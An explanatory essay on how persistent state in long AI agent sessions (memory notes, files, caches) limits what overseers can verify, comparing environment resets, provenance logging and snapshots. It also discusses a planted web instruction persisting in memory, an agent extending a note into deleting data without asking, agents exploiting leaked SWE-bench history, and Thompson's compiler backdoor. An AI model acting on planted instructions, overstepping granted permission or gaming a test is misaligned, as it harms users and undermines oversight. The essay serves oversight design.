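# How accumulated state in long AI agent sessions changes what oversight can verify

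## What an agent keeps between steps and what an overseer can check

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or editing a file, and receives the result of each one before choosing the next. Some agents now work on a single project for days or weeks, leaving behind files, installed programs, running processes and written notes. Anything left by earlier steps that can affect later ones is called persistent state. It lets an agent continue working without relearning a codebase or a user's habits every time. It also makes work harder for the overseer, the person, organisation or monitoring system that checks what the agent did, because the explanation for today's action may lie in something that happened a month ago.

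### The loop and the code around it

Most agents run the same basic loop. Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, finds it in coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and in personal assistants such as OpenClaw. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how it runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, instructions and a list of tools. If the model asks to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The loop ends when the model replies with a message that doesn't request a tool. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The final message may be a single line, and Bolin notes that the main output is often the code the agent changed on the user's machine.

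*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) defines the harness as everything that executes between model calls: it runs the tools, formats their results, assembles the prompt, shortens the history when it grows too long, and reads and writes memory. The harness also gives the model text that the user never typed. Before the user's first message, Codex inserts a description of which files and network connections the agent may use, rules for when to ask permission, instructions gathered from several files, and the current working directory. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists similar additions and advises that a rule the user did not write may have come from one of them.

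An outside reader cannot always see everything the model acted on. When a Codex conversation passes a set length, the harness compacts it, replacing it with a shorter list of items that includes an encrypted block the user cannot read. The model's reasoning carried over from earlier steps is also encrypted, though it comes with a readable summary. Claude Code compacts the conversation into an ordinary summary, which Anthropic warns may omit detailed instructions from early in the conversation.

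### Where state lives

An agent's state sits in five places, which differ in how long they last.

| Place | What it holds | After the session ends |
|---|---|---|
| Working context | The text the model sees at a given step: instructions, loaded notes, recent messages and tool results | A new session starts with a new one |
| Session transcript | Messages, tool calls and results, usually in a file | Stays until a person or a clean-up routine deletes it |
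| Persistent memory | Notes or records that later sessions can read | Stays |
| The machine | Files, packages, caches, credentials, running processes | Stays unless someone rebuilds the machine |
| The outside world | Sent messages, database entries, deployed software, payments | Stays, often with no way to undo it |

Shah and Kathrotia classify state in nearly the same way but treat the machine and the outside world as one store, the environment. The distinction between the two matters when something has gone wrong. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it and can restore the old version, but these checkpoints cover only file changes, not changes to a remote database or a deployment. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of research on agents with persistent state, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) also include items that few people would call memory, such as permissions,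 lists of open tasks and the conditions that trigger an agent to act unprompted. They point out that a stored credential can keep granting access long after the user meant it to expire.

The model writes much of its own persistent memory. Claude Code's version, called auto memory, is on by default. The model saves notes based on the user's corrections and preferences, and the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the main file, whichever comes first, into every new session. Anthropic describes the notes as context, not enforced configuration, so they influence the model without binding it. They are plain text, and the user can edit or delete them at any time. Codex has a similar feature, which is off by default. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, the harness generates the memory files in the background once a conversation has been idle for long enough. An auditor reading the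 transcript of that conversation may therefore find no record of the memory being written, although the memory folder does keep some supporting evidence from earlier conversations.

By default, Claude Code deletes most session transcripts after 30 days, but this clean-up does not remove auto memory files, according to Anthropic's guide to the program's stored data. A note in memory can therefore keep shaping an agent's behaviour after the only record of the conversation behind it has been deleted. Users can also stop the program from writing transcripts at all.

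### Fresh and persistent environments

A fresh environment is one that the operator rebuilds from a known starting image (a saved copy of the operating system and tools) before each task. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes a commercial example, in which each cloud session of Claude Code gets a new virtual machine and a new copy of the user's code repository. The session includes everything the user committed to the repository, including instruction files, but nothing the user installed or configured only on a personal machine.

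When an agent resets after each task, its behaviour depends on the model, the prompt, the starting image and chance, since models pick their words partly at random. If the agent can reach the internet, its behaviour also depends on what the internet returns. Ding and colleagues call such agents episodic and explain that designers like them because the past is irrelevant. If the current prompt is clean and the current tool calls are authorised, the agent is well behaved, whatever happened in earlier tasks.

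A persistent agent breaks that argument. Write s(t) for everything that persists at step t. Then

s(t+1) = F(s(t), action, observation, chance)

Here the action is what the model chose to do, the observation is what came back, and F is the set of rules by which the harness, the machine and the outside world turn these into the next state. The action itself depends on s(t), because the harness builds the prompt partly from stored state. Since s(t) came from s(t−1) in the same way, the current state depends on every earlier action, observation and random event. In a fresh environment this history begins at the start of the task, when s equals the known image, whereas in a persistent environment it begins with the first session.

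The equation helps explain why people propose such different remedies. It implies that someone with a complete copy of s(t) needs no history to study what the agent will do next, because the copy already includes anything from the past that could affect it. But the copy does not reveal how the state came about, since many histories lead to the same state. A stored note looks the same whether the user dictated it or the model inferred it from an irritable remark. Complete copies are also hard to get when part of the state is on other companies' servers.

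The slow build-up does not require an attacker. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) uses similar notation for OpenClaw and defines the long-term state as the memory, instruction and identity files that the agent reloads across sessions. The study excludes malicious add-ons to examine how ordinary, harmless-looking conversations corrupt those files. Its measure of harm weights the main memory file and the core instruction file three times as heavily as short-term notes. Ding and colleagues give an example in which a preference for fast checkout, built up over many exchanges, becomes permission to skip confirmation on a purchase.

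### Four things an overseer may want to verify

Overseers may use the same record to find out what the agent did, what caused it, whether it would happen again, and what condition the system is in now. Shah and Kathrotia similarly write that an operator must be able to establish why an agent acted, which input was responsible, and whether a recovery restored a safe state. Ding and colleagues use the term "temporal accountability" for a system's ability to record what it knew, when it knew it, and why it acted, and to identify and repair state that later proves contaminated. How well the transcript of a single session can answer these questions depends on the question and the environment.

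The transcript is most complete on what the agent did. A good transcript contains every tool call with its arguments and output, whether or not the environment was fresh. Existing logs have gaps even here. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which researchers ran recorded agent sessions through a rule-checking monitor and found that the logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. Persistence adds a less obvious gap. A command such as "make clean" deletes whatever a configuration file in the project specifies. If an earlier session edited that file, the current session's transcript may contain the command without showing what it now does. In a fresh environment, the reader can look the file up in the starting image or the repository.

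The causes of an agent's behavior are harder to check. If the agent started in a fresh environment, the cause must be in the model, the prompt, the environment image or something returned to the agent during the session. An overseer may find it difficult to tell which one is responsible, but can list all the possibilities. With a persistent agent, the overseer can't be sure the list is complete, because the transcript may include a note, tool or setting without showing where it came from.

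A single transcript cannot show whether the behaviour would recur, in a fresh or a persistent environment, because it records only one run of a random process. The overseer needs to rerun the task many times. If the agent deletes nothing in 60 independent reruns, the true rate of deletion is below about 5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This calculation assumes that every rerun starts from the same state as the original. The overseer can restore that state in a fresh environment by rebuilding the image, but in a persistent one later steps have probably overwritten it.

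When each task starts in a fresh environment, an overseer has little need to check the machine's present condition, because the operator discards the machine afterward and starts the next task from the image. Committed code and effects on the outside world remain, and the overseer can look for both in the transcript. If the machine persists between sessions, someone has to inspect it, because the latest transcript contains that session's changes but not the machine's earlier state or what background processes have done since.

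### A running example

Suppose a developer uses a coding agent in one repository on one laptop for six weeks. In session 3, the agent installs a package that finds large, unused folders. In session 8, still in the first week, the developer gets tired of approving the removal of temporary files one by one and tells the agent to stop asking. The agent writes in its persistent memory that the user does not want confirmations during clean-ups. In session 21, in the sixth week, the developer asks the agent to free some disk space. The agent runs the package, picks a directory of old experiment results from the list it returns, and deletes the directory without asking.

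A reader who has only the transcript of session 21 can see the request, the package's output, the delete command and its success, and that the agent asked the developer no questions. If the harness logs the prompts it assembles, the reader can also see the wording of the note.

The reader cannot tell whether the developer asked for the note, or whether the request concerned only temporary files and the model extended it to everything. The transcript of session 8 might answer that, but under Claude Code's default settings the clean-up would have deleted it by now, and under Codex's design the note might never have appeared in it. The reader also cannot tell why the package listed that directory as unused, though a setting from session 3 may be the reason. Permission settings may also have played a part. In Claude Code, a note in memory can lead the model not to ask, but it cannot switch off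 the harness's own permission prompts. A permission mode or a rule in a settings file can, and somebody may have set either one in any of the twenty earlier sessions.

The reader also cannot tell from the transcript whether the behaviour will recur or what state the system is in now. Deleting the note might stop the behaviour or might make no difference. The reader knows that one directory is gone, but not whether sessions 9 to 20 removed others because of the same note, whether the note is still there, or whether the package left a process running.

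### Four positions

Research has so far focused more on building up state than on cleaning it up. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works by the operations on state they address, allowing several labels per work. Of these, 269 covered retrieving state and 200 covered writing it, while 88 covered auditing, 66 forgetting and 27 rollback, the return of state to an earlier version. Only 72 dealt with authority, meaning who or what permits a piece of state to influence an action. None reported how often recovery from corrupted state succeeds or what resources it requires. Ding and colleagues call these counts scoping estimates, not a census, but their searches deliberately favoured work on governance and recovery, so the search method is unlikely to explain the imbalance. In response to the objection that most agent state is disposable, they argue that the neglect is sensible only for state that really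 is disposable, and that credentials, learned procedures and standing preferences are not. The counts measure what researchers study, which is only indirect evidence of how well deployed products handle the problem.

People take four positions on how to handle accumulated state. The first is to reset the environment before every task, so that there is little accumulated state to explain. The second is to let state accumulate but record its provenance, by logging the source and step behind each piece as the harness moves it from one store to another. The third is to take snapshots, which are saved copies of the files, the memory or the whole machine, and compare them over time to see what changed. The fourth is to test the agent together with its history, because an agent with six weeks of notes may behave differently from the same model with none.

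The four can be combined, and existing products already do this to a degree. Each cloud session of Claude Code resets the machine, but the repository persists, and anyone can use its version history to compare one commit with the next.

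## The case for starting every task in a clean environment

The case for resetting comes mainly from systems administration, with support from software building and computational science. Systems administrators struggled with accumulated state long before AI agents existed. A company's servers start out alike, but administrators patch and repair them for years, sometimes by hand and in a hurry, until no two behave the same way and nobody can explain the differences.

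### Servers that drift apart

Traugott and Brown (2002), in *Why Order Matters*, sort computer management into divergence, convergence and congruence. In a divergent organisation, live machines drift from the baseline the administrators believe they have. In a convergent one, a tool regularly checks some files and settings and moves them back towards the baseline. In a congruent one, each machine matches a full description of its disk, except for user data and logs.

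The paper includes a quick test for identifying divergent, convergent and congruent teams. A divergent team will give different answers when asked how it changes a live machine, how it builds a new one, and how it updates one that was switched off. A convergent team can usually say how many files it manages, typically a few hundred at most. A congruent team can rebuild its oldest and most complicated machine unattended in about an hour, and needs backups only for user data.

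The problem with convergence is the files that nobody manages. Traugott and Brown argue that no one can decide whether a difference in such a file matters, because that depends on changes nobody has thought of yet. The software developer Martin Fowler later supplied the usual terms for this problem. A snowflake server is a machine that years of hand adjustment have made unlike any other (Fowler, 2012). *Phoenix Server* (2012) defines configuration drift as ad hoc, unrecorded changes to a system. The remedy is a phoenix server, which operators regularly destroy and rebuild from scratch. Fowler concedes that re-applying a configuration to a running server is faster and less disruptive than rebuilding it, and recommends doing both, but re-applying corrects drift only in the areas the tool is set up to control. *Immutable Server* takes the idea to its logical conclusion, in which operators never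 modify a running server and instead replace it whenever they want a change.

*Testable System Administration* defends the opposing view that a machine's starting state stops mattering if a tool keeps repairing the machine towards a desired state. That seems right for whatever the tool covers. Even Traugott and Brown grant that such convergent systems heal themselves better than congruent ones, where someone has to notice the deviation and order a rebuild. Coverage is the weak point for AI agents, though, because an agent can create a file anywhere it has permission to write, and a list of managed files drawn up in advance won't include a script the agent later invents.

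### Ten changes, 3,628,800 orders

Two machines can receive the same changes in a different order and end up different. Suppose the coding agent that worked with the developer on one laptop for six weeks installs the disk-cleaning package, which writes a default settings file. Someone also edits that file to protect the folder of experiment results. If the installation comes first, the protection stays. If the edited file was already there, perhaps copied from another computer, the installation may overwrite it, and the package would then list the folder as unused. An inventory of changes would be the same in both cases.

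M changes can happen in M! orders (M × (M−1) × … × 1), so ten changes have 3,628,800 possible orders. Traugott and Brown calculate that trying every order of eight changes, at one hour per test, would take 4.6 years. Ten changes would take about 414 years. Their own recipe for building one kind of server cluster had sequences of up to 121 operations.

The factorial overstates the practical problem, since most changes don't interact and many orders lead to the same machine. Traugott and Brown reply that nobody can reliably tell in advance which changes are independent. They cite work by John Hart and Jeffrey D'Amelia on Red Hat Linux packages, where installation order could matter even though the packages declared no dependency on each other. But an agent that has made ten changes has made them in only one order, which a complete log would show. The factorial applies when an overseer knows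 what the agent installed but not when, or when a tester wants assurance about every machine that agents might build in future.

Traugott and Brown conclude that the cheapest way to keep two machines identical is to make the same changes on both, in the same order. Their preferred tool records every change, starting with the installation of the operating system, and replays the changes onto an empty disk when a machine is lost. Clean rebuilding therefore depends on a good record, so the case for resetting is less opposed to record-keeping than it first appears. The evidence is also weaker than the confident tone suggests. Traugott and Brown developed the tool they recommend, and they call their theory a thought experiment, not a proof. They estimate by calculation that conversion pays for itself in under eight months, and say this agrees with their experience at sites they converted.

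### Faults that wait for the next change

Drift is harder to manage because it can go unnoticed until something breaks. *Seeking Closure in an Open World* (Couch, Hart and colleagues, 2003) uses the term latent variable for a fact about a system that stays invisible until it causes a failure. One example is the manufacturer of a Linux server's network card. While the server has only one card, it works and would pass a test, so nobody has any reason to care who made the card. When an administrator adds a second, identical card, a known bug sends traffic out through the wrong one.

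*Modeling Next Generation Configuration Management Tools* (Burgess and Couch, 2006) describes the same problem in terms of commands. A command succeeds only if certain conditions hold, and often the administrator has forgotten some of them or never knew them. The machine's state then differs from what the administrator believes it to be. In the paper's example, the drawing program Xfig depends on another program, GhostScript, and can't produce PostScript figures if someone has installed the wrong version of it.

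Better tools have not eliminated the problem. In 2025 the internet company Cloudflare suffered an outage of 1.1.1.1, its public service for looking up internet addresses. According to the encyclopedia sysdesign-wiki, the cause was a configuration error that lay dormant for 38 days until a later change triggered it. In its general account, such failures combine a wrong edit, a condition that keeps the error from having any effect, and a trigger, usually another configuration change. Until the trigger occurs, alerts and tests miss the error because they check current behaviour, which is still normal.

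Finding such traps by analysing the machine may be difficult. Sun (2007), in *Complexity of System Configuration Management*, proves that several parts of configuration management are NP-hard in the general case, which means that no known method solves them in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Sun also studies how administrators keep the work manageable, for example by limiting which machines they will deal with. According to Couch and colleagues, support staff at Tufts University certified a few baseline configurations for desktop computers. They would not debug a machine whose owner had installed custom hardware or software. If they couldn't repair it, they offered to restore it to the baseline. The justification for this reset policy is that investigating an unknown history takes more work than discarding it.

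### Building the same program twice

Starting clean is only useful if "clean" means the same thing each time. Traugott and Brown repeatedly saw a package list that had built machines correctly fail a few weeks later, because the public servers had switched to newer versions. Software developers have since developed a stricter procedure for turning source code into a program, called the reproducible build.

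The developers first declare every input: the exact version of the source code, the compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions), the libraries, and the build commands. They usually identify each input by a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes. Then they run the build in isolation, with access only to the declared inputs, so it can't use a library that happens to be on the developer's machine or download a newer one. They also have to hold less obvious inputs constant, such as the clock, the language settings, and the order in which the system lists files. For example, the title page of *Reproducibility in Software Engineering* (Dellaiera, 2024) shows the time the document was built, to the second. Rebuilding the document would change that line, and therefore the file, unless the build took the time from a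 declared input.

If the developers have controlled everything that affects the build, a second build produces the same output, bit for bit. Finally, other people repeat the build on their own machines and compare hashes. If the hashes match, users can conclude that the published program comes from the published source and that nobody tampered with it on the developer's computer, unless every builder's machine was compromised in the same way. Users don't have to trust the developer's account of the build.

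Nix, a package manager that Eelco Dolstra began developing in 2003, applies much of this to whole machines. It stores each package in a directory whose name contains a hash of the package's inputs. A new version gets its own directory instead of overwriting the old one, so two programs can use different versions of the same library. Installing A and then B leaves the same packages as installing B and then A, which removes much of the order dependence that worried Traugott and Brown. In *Thoughts on systems management methods*, Kauhaus calls their paper a career-changing moment and discusses it as background to a hosting company's move to NixOS, an operating system built on Nix. Declaring a build's inputs doesn't by itself guarantee bit-for-bit identical output, since the build can still record the time, and Nix doesn't manage the contents of databases and home directories.

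Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a deeper limit in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His example was a compiler with two hidden modifications. When it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password. When it compiles a new version of itself, it adds both modifications again. The attacker can then delete the modifications from the source code, so anyone who reads the source of the login program and the compiler will find nothing wrong. The back door remains because the old compiler binary keeps putting it back.

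Thompson's compiler is a case of persistent state in which an early action affects everything afterwards and leaves no trace in the files that people inspect. If the starting image contains the bad compiler, each reset restores it, and independent builders who all use it will get matching hashes. David A. Wheeler later developed a check that builds the suspect compiler's source using a second, unrelated compiler and compares the results. An overseer who resets agents' environments still has to examine the image before trusting it, but has only one image to examine instead of thousands of machines with separate histories.

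### What hidden state does to notebooks

The largest measurement of what happens when people work for a long time without starting clean comes from scientists' use of Jupyter notebooks. A Jupyter notebook is a document that mixes text, blocks of code called cells, and the results of running them. While the notebook is open, a background process keeps every variable in memory. The user can run cells in any order, and can delete a cell without deleting the variables it created. If someone sets a threshold in one cell, runs the cell and then deletes it, the rest of the notebook will still work until a restart clears the memory.

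Pimentel, Murta and colleagues, in *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks* (2019), collected 1.4 million notebooks from GitHub and tried to run those that specified a Python version and had a clear execution order. Of 863,878 attempts, 24.11 per cent finished without an error and 4.03 per cent gave the same results as the saved notebook. The most common causes of failure were missing dependencies, hidden state and out-of-order execution, and data that the program couldn't reach. In 36 per cent of the notebooks, some cells had been run out of order.

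Hidden variables do not explain all of the missing 96 per cent. A notebook can fail because its author never uploaded the data, and many notebooks on GitHub are exercises or abandoned drafts. An automated run also stops at errors that a person would try to fix. For *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (2026), researchers ran the code of 19 notebooks by hand, reading the documentation, downloading datasets and troubleshooting errors as a scientist would. *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks* (2025), a follow-up by Pimentel's team, gives a better estimate of the effect of cell order. Trying different orders raised the share of reproducible notebooks from 4.90 to 15.04 per cent. Order alone therefore accounted for about ten percentage points, and most notebooks remained irreproducible. Missing dependencies often result from persistent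 state too, because the author installed the package months earlier and forgot that the notebook needed it.

These notebooks presumably worked for the people who wrote them, and only a run from a clean start revealed their hidden dependencies. An overseer can use resets in the same way even where an agent normally works in a persistent environment, by rebuilding the machine from its declared contents, running the agent's program there, and checking whether it still works. If it doesn't, the agent's work depends on something that neither the repository nor the image accounts for.

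### One episode standing for all the others

The strongest reason to reset the environment before every task is that test results then also apply to real use. An episode here is one task, from start to reset. Let p be the probability that an agent does something unacceptable in an episode that starts from the known image. As with the 60 reruns without a deletion, if n independent episodes pass without an unacceptable act, p is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. For 3,000 such episodes, the bound is 0.1 per cent. When the operator resets the environment every time, the ten-thousandth episode in real use starts from the same image as the tests, so the same bound applies to it.

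With persistent state, episode k starts from whatever the first k−1 episodes left behind, and has its own probability p(k). The tests bound p(1), but they don't bound p(21) unless someone can also show how much the accumulated state can change the agent's behaviour. That state might make the agent safer, since a note could help it avoid a mistake, but the testers don't know whether it does.

Ding and colleagues make a similar point by listing five properties that any agent with lasting state should preserve. Authority shouldn't grow as information moves through the system. Information given for one purpose or user shouldn't spread to others. Deleting an item should also delete what the agent derived from it. Every item should keep its provenance, and it should be possible to trace what a rollback has to undo. An agent that resets satisfies all five automatically because it keeps no state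 that could violate them, while a persistent agent needs a mechanism to enforce each one. For example, if a malicious web page plants an instruction in an agent that resets, the instruction can do harm only until the task ends. In persistent memory, the same instruction can take effect weeks later, when nothing in the current prompt looks suspicious and filtering that prompt would not help.

The argument holds only if the tasks in use resemble those in the tests, the developer has not changed the model, and earlier episodes have left nothing in the outside world for the agent to find in later ones. Under these conditions, the reset ensures that the failure rate has no hidden dependence on how long the agent has been in service. But a rate of 0.1 per cent still means ten failures on average over 10,000 episodes.

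### How agent products and test suites reset

Developers of test suites have largely accepted this reasoning. SWE-bench, a widely used test of whether models can fix real bugs in open-source projects, runs each problem in its own container, an isolated environment started from a saved image. Otherwise, one model's attempt could alter the conditions for the next. The images are built in layers, starting with a base system, then the libraries that a given version of a project needs, then the individual problem. Building them takes time, so testers can choose which layers to keep between runs.

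In September 2025, researchers at Meta reported that some SWE-bench containers included project history from after the bug had been fixed, and that agents had found the solution by searching it. Starting every run from the same clean image did not prevent this, because the history was part of the image.

Commercial coding agents reset their environments when they run in the cloud, as Claude Code's cloud sessions do, but mostly keep them when they run on the user's own computer. The cloud version of Codex, as OpenAI described it in 2025, creates a container, copies in the repository and runs the user's setup script. It saves the result for up to 12 hours so that later tasks can skip the setup, and an optional maintenance script can update the saved copy.

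Whether this kind of cache weakens the single-episode argument depends on who can write to it. If only the setup script fills the cache and later tasks work on copies, those tasks all share a starting state. A script that installs "the latest version" of a library will produce different caches on different days, as Traugott and Brown found with their package lists, so an auditor needs to know which cache a task used. If the agent can write to the cache during a task and the next task reads from it, the environment is persistent, even if the product's documentation calls it something else. Identifying each cached item by a hash of its inputs, as Nix does, keeps most of the speed and lets an auditor check what the cache contained.

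### What resetting costs

The obvious objection is lost work. An agent that has spent a day learning how a large codebase fits together must start again tomorrow, and the user pays for the reading twice. Rebuilding machines also takes time, which Traugott and Brown put at ten minutes for a simple workstation and up to two hours for a node in a complex cluster. Images and caches have since made rebuilding much faster, but they restore installed software, not what the agent worked out about the project. Teams can reduce the loss by saving what is worth keeping in the repository, where people can review it. That takes discipline, and teams must decide at the end of each task what will matter later, which latent variables make hard.

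Some tasks fail if the environment is reset. The developer with the full laptop wanted the agent to free up space, but a fresh virtual machine wouldn't contain the old experiment results that needed deleting. The stock-ordering agent in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* gets quotes from suppliers, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places an order and then waits three weeks for the goods. If the operator wiped its state after the order went out, the agent might notice the shortage and order again. The operator could treat the whole three weeks as one episode and reset only between episodes, but this would lose most of the benefit of resetting, because state would build up during the episode and testers can't run 3,000 three-week trials.

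The design that article recommends is closer to Traugott and Brown's journal. The system records the result of each step that interacts with the outside world. After a crash, the program starts again from the beginning, skips the steps recorded as complete, and rebuilds its state from the recorded results. This meets the objection about lost work, provided the record is complete. However, it doesn't protect the agent against a bad decision made before the crash, because the program restores that decision along with everything else.

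The common compromise in coding is to clear the model's context and keep the files. Anthropic described one version in a November 2025 engineering article on long-running agents. The first session sets up the project, with a list of features to build and a progress file. Each later session starts with an empty context, reads the progress file and version history, works on one feature, commits the code and updates the progress file for the next session. This keeps old tool output from filling the context and leaves a series of commits that a person can read.

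Clearing an agent's context between sessions gives an overseer only a partial reset. It discards the working context, which is the part of the agent's state that a transcript records best, but keeps the files, installed packages and notes, so session 21 still depends on sessions 1 to 20. Version control tracks only the files the agent commits, so it misses packages installed outside the repository. It can show when a line in the progress file changed, but not whether the line was true.

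## The case for keeping state and recording where it came from

A provenance record would show where each line of an agent's progress file came from, so supporters of this approach see no need to clear old state before an audit. Operating-system researchers have worked on tracing state to its origins since the early 2000s, because computers that run for months are hard to investigate after a break-in.

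### A graph of sources and steps

The usual vocabulary comes from W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a data model from the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web. The model has three types of node. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a message or an idea. An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or generates entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, so the word covers people and organisations as well as software. Named relations connect the nodes. For the developer whose coding agent deleted a directory of old experiment results in session 21, part of the graph would look like this:

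```
clean-up in session 21
  used --> memory note
             wasGeneratedBy --> session 8
                                  used --> developer's message
  used --> list of unused folders
             wasGeneratedBy --> package run
                                  used --> settings file

wasGeneratedBy --> installation in session 3
  wasAssociatedWith --> coding agent
                          actedOnBehalfOf --> developer
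```

The arrows in this graph point back in time, so an overseer can follow them from the deletion back to what the developer typed in session 8. The transcript of session 21 doesn't contain that text.

An entity's aspects are fixed, so an edited file counts as a new entity. W3C's example is a car driven from Boston to Cambridge, which can be two entities in the model, one for each city. If the agent had reworded its note in session 12, the graph would have to include both versions and show which one the agent read in session 21.

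The graph also has no wasDerivedFrom relation, PROV's term for derivation, between the note and the developer's message, though a reader might expect one. Session 8 used the message and generated the note, which W3C considers necessary for derivation but not sufficient. If a painter mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas, the painting does not derive from that colour. Similarly, the agent might have based its note on a file it read in the same session. W3C leaves it to others to work out when a derivation exists.

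*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the provenance model to cover prompts, model calls and responses. Its test case is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where an agent's decision about one layer affects its decision about the next, so one mistake can spread through the whole print.

### Following a break-in backwards

In 2003, researchers at the University of Michigan presented BackTracker, a tool for finding out how an intruder got into a computer. *SoK* (2023), a survey of system auditing research by Inam, Chen and colleagues, credits it as the first demonstration that provenance could be used to investigate intrusions. BackTracker logs events in which one object on the machine affects another, and records the source, the affected object and the time of each. A file comes to depend on any process that writes it, and a process on any file it reads.

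The investigator starts with something suspicious, such as an altered file, and the earliest time it was known to be wrong. The algorithm puts that object in a graph, with that time as its limit, and reads the log from the latest event to the earliest. If an event affected an object already in the graph and came before that object's limit, the algorithm adds the event's source to the graph, with the time of the event as the source's limit. When the algorithm reaches the beginning of the log, the investigator looks through the graph for the point where the influence came in from outside.

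Here is the procedure applied to the missing results, which the developer notices at time 10:

| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | The developer edits the package's settings file | Skipped, since the settings file isn't in the graph |
| 8 | The session 21 process deletes the results | Adds the session 21 process, limit 8 |
| 7 | The package sends its list to that process | Adds the package, limit 7 |
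| 6 | The package reads its settings file | Adds the settings file, limit 6 |
| 5 | The session 21 process reads the memory note | Adds the note, limit 5 |
| 4 | The session 15 process writes a test report | Skipped |
| 3 | The session 8 process writes the note | Adds the session 8 process, limit 3 |
| 2 | The developer's message reaches that process | Adds the message |
| 1 | The installer writes the settings file | Adds the installer |

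The search finds two origins, the message in session 8 and the installation in session 3. It excludes the edit at time 9, which came too late to have affected the deletion.

BackTracker's developers tested it on a honeypot, a machine deliberately left open to attack. On one day in March 2003 they noticed that someone had altered the login program. The log for those 24 hours contained 155,344 objects and about 1.2 million events. Tracing back from the login program reduced this to 5,281 objects and 9,825 events, and filtering left 24 objects and 28 events. The remaining graph showed that the intruder had come in through the web server and downloaded a set of tools. Later, one of the researchers logged in, found a strange file and ran it out of curiosity, which replaced the login program. BackTracker followed this trail through several login sessions. On a very busy machine, logging slowed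 the system by 9 per cent and produced 1.2 gigabytes of data a day.

The filtering is less reassuring for AI agents. The researchers told the tool to ignore certain files, including the command history. Each new command shell reads that file when it starts and commonly writes to it when it exits, so the file connects every shell session to all the earlier ones. The researchers acknowledged that ignoring such files could remove a vital link. An agent's memory file has the same pattern of reads and writes, but an overseer can't ignore it because it may have caused the action.

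The trail also breaks when information leaves the machine. If an intruder steals a password and uses it to log in a week later, BackTracker can trace events back to that login but can't connect it to the theft. An agent that posts something to an outside service and reads it back later would leave a similar gap.

### One process, five hundred inputs

The algorithm works best when processes are short. Suppose a process has been running for weeks and has read 500 inputs. The operating system can log what goes in and out but not what happens inside, so a cautious investigator has to assume that each later output depends on all 500. A hundred such outputs would then have 50,000 possible links to the inputs, even if each output came from only one input. Researchers call this dependence explosion.

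*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) gives an example in which a web browser user visited 11 websites and read 14 emails over 29 minutes. One email linked to a malicious program. A graph tracing the program's origin included 225 browser connections, any of which could have delivered it. Timing didn't identify the right one, because the browser saves files with a delay and the connection closest in time was to Google.

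Their tool, BEEP, divides a process into execution units. Most long-running programs have a main loop that waits for an event, such as a click or a network request, handles it, and waits for the next. Lee and colleagues examined 94 such programs, from web servers to text editors, and found this structure in all of them. BEEP uses a few training runs to find the loops, then modifies the program to log the start of each pass. Each pass is one execution unit, and an output depends only on the inputs of its own unit unless something connects that unit to another.

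BEEP also logs when one unit hands work to another, for example when a browser tab queues a file for a different part of the program to save. It leaves out shared bookkeeping, such as a buffer that every unit updates, because logging that would link all the units together again.

To measure the effect, Lee and colleagues had someone use a laptop with the modified programs for 24 hours, then traced back from 100 randomly chosen files. The average graph had 786 edges with ordinary logging and 67 with BEEP. Graphs were 13.5 times smaller on average, and more than ten times smaller for 74 of the files. BEEP slowed programs by less than 1.4 per cent and made logs about 12 per cent larger on average. For the random files they reported only graph size, which doesn't establish that every true link survived. Three staged attacks provide better evidence of accuracy, because in those BEEP kept the real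 path and removed the clutter.

BEEP can miss a handover that never occurred in the training runs. *MPI* (2017) needs no training runs because people mark the program's high-level tasks, such as browser tabs, in its source code. It reports cleaner graphs and lower overhead. Both methods require changes to each program. Inam and colleagues also point out that a compromised program can misreport where its units begin and end.

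### What full logs cost

Inam and colleagues found that storage is a major obstacle to using these methods. Published estimates range from 1 to 33 gigabytes of logs per machine per day, so six weeks on the developer's laptop would produce between 42 gigabytes and 1.4 terabytes. Many organisations won't pay to keep that much. Commercial products often overwrite their logs after a few months, or even a few days, and intruders can remain unnoticed for longer than that. Searching the logs is also slow, and some simple queries take days on general-purpose databases.

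One response is to drop log entries that seem redundant. Inam and colleagues rebuilt eight methods for doing this and ran them on public data from simulated attacks. On one dataset, the most aggressive method removed 92 per cent of the log, and the share of attack windows that a detection program caught fell from 87 to 14 per cent. Methods that removed about a tenth of the log did not affect detection. By combining all eight methods with ordinary file compression, a company that can now afford to keep three days of logs could keep a year and a half. But it would have to decompress the logs before searching them, and would still lose whatever the eight methods had removed.

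An agent's transcript should be much smaller than a system log, but it would not show which settings file the disk-cleaning package read, so an overseer who wants the full graph needs both.

### The working context as a long-lived process

A language model computes each word of its output from its whole context. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), a study of how models explain software failures, notes that the result depends on what a prompt includes, what it omits and its order. If the context holds 500 tool results, any of them may have influenced the next command, just as any of 225 connections may have delivered the malicious program.

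BEEP divides a program's execution at each pass through its loop, which works because each pass usually handles a separate input. An agent also runs in a loop, but its context carries every earlier tool result into the next pass, so dividing its execution there separates nothing. Compaction doesn't help either, because the summary may depend on everything it replaced. The closest thing an agent has to an execution unit is a separate context, such as a new session or a second agent that receives only the material for one job.

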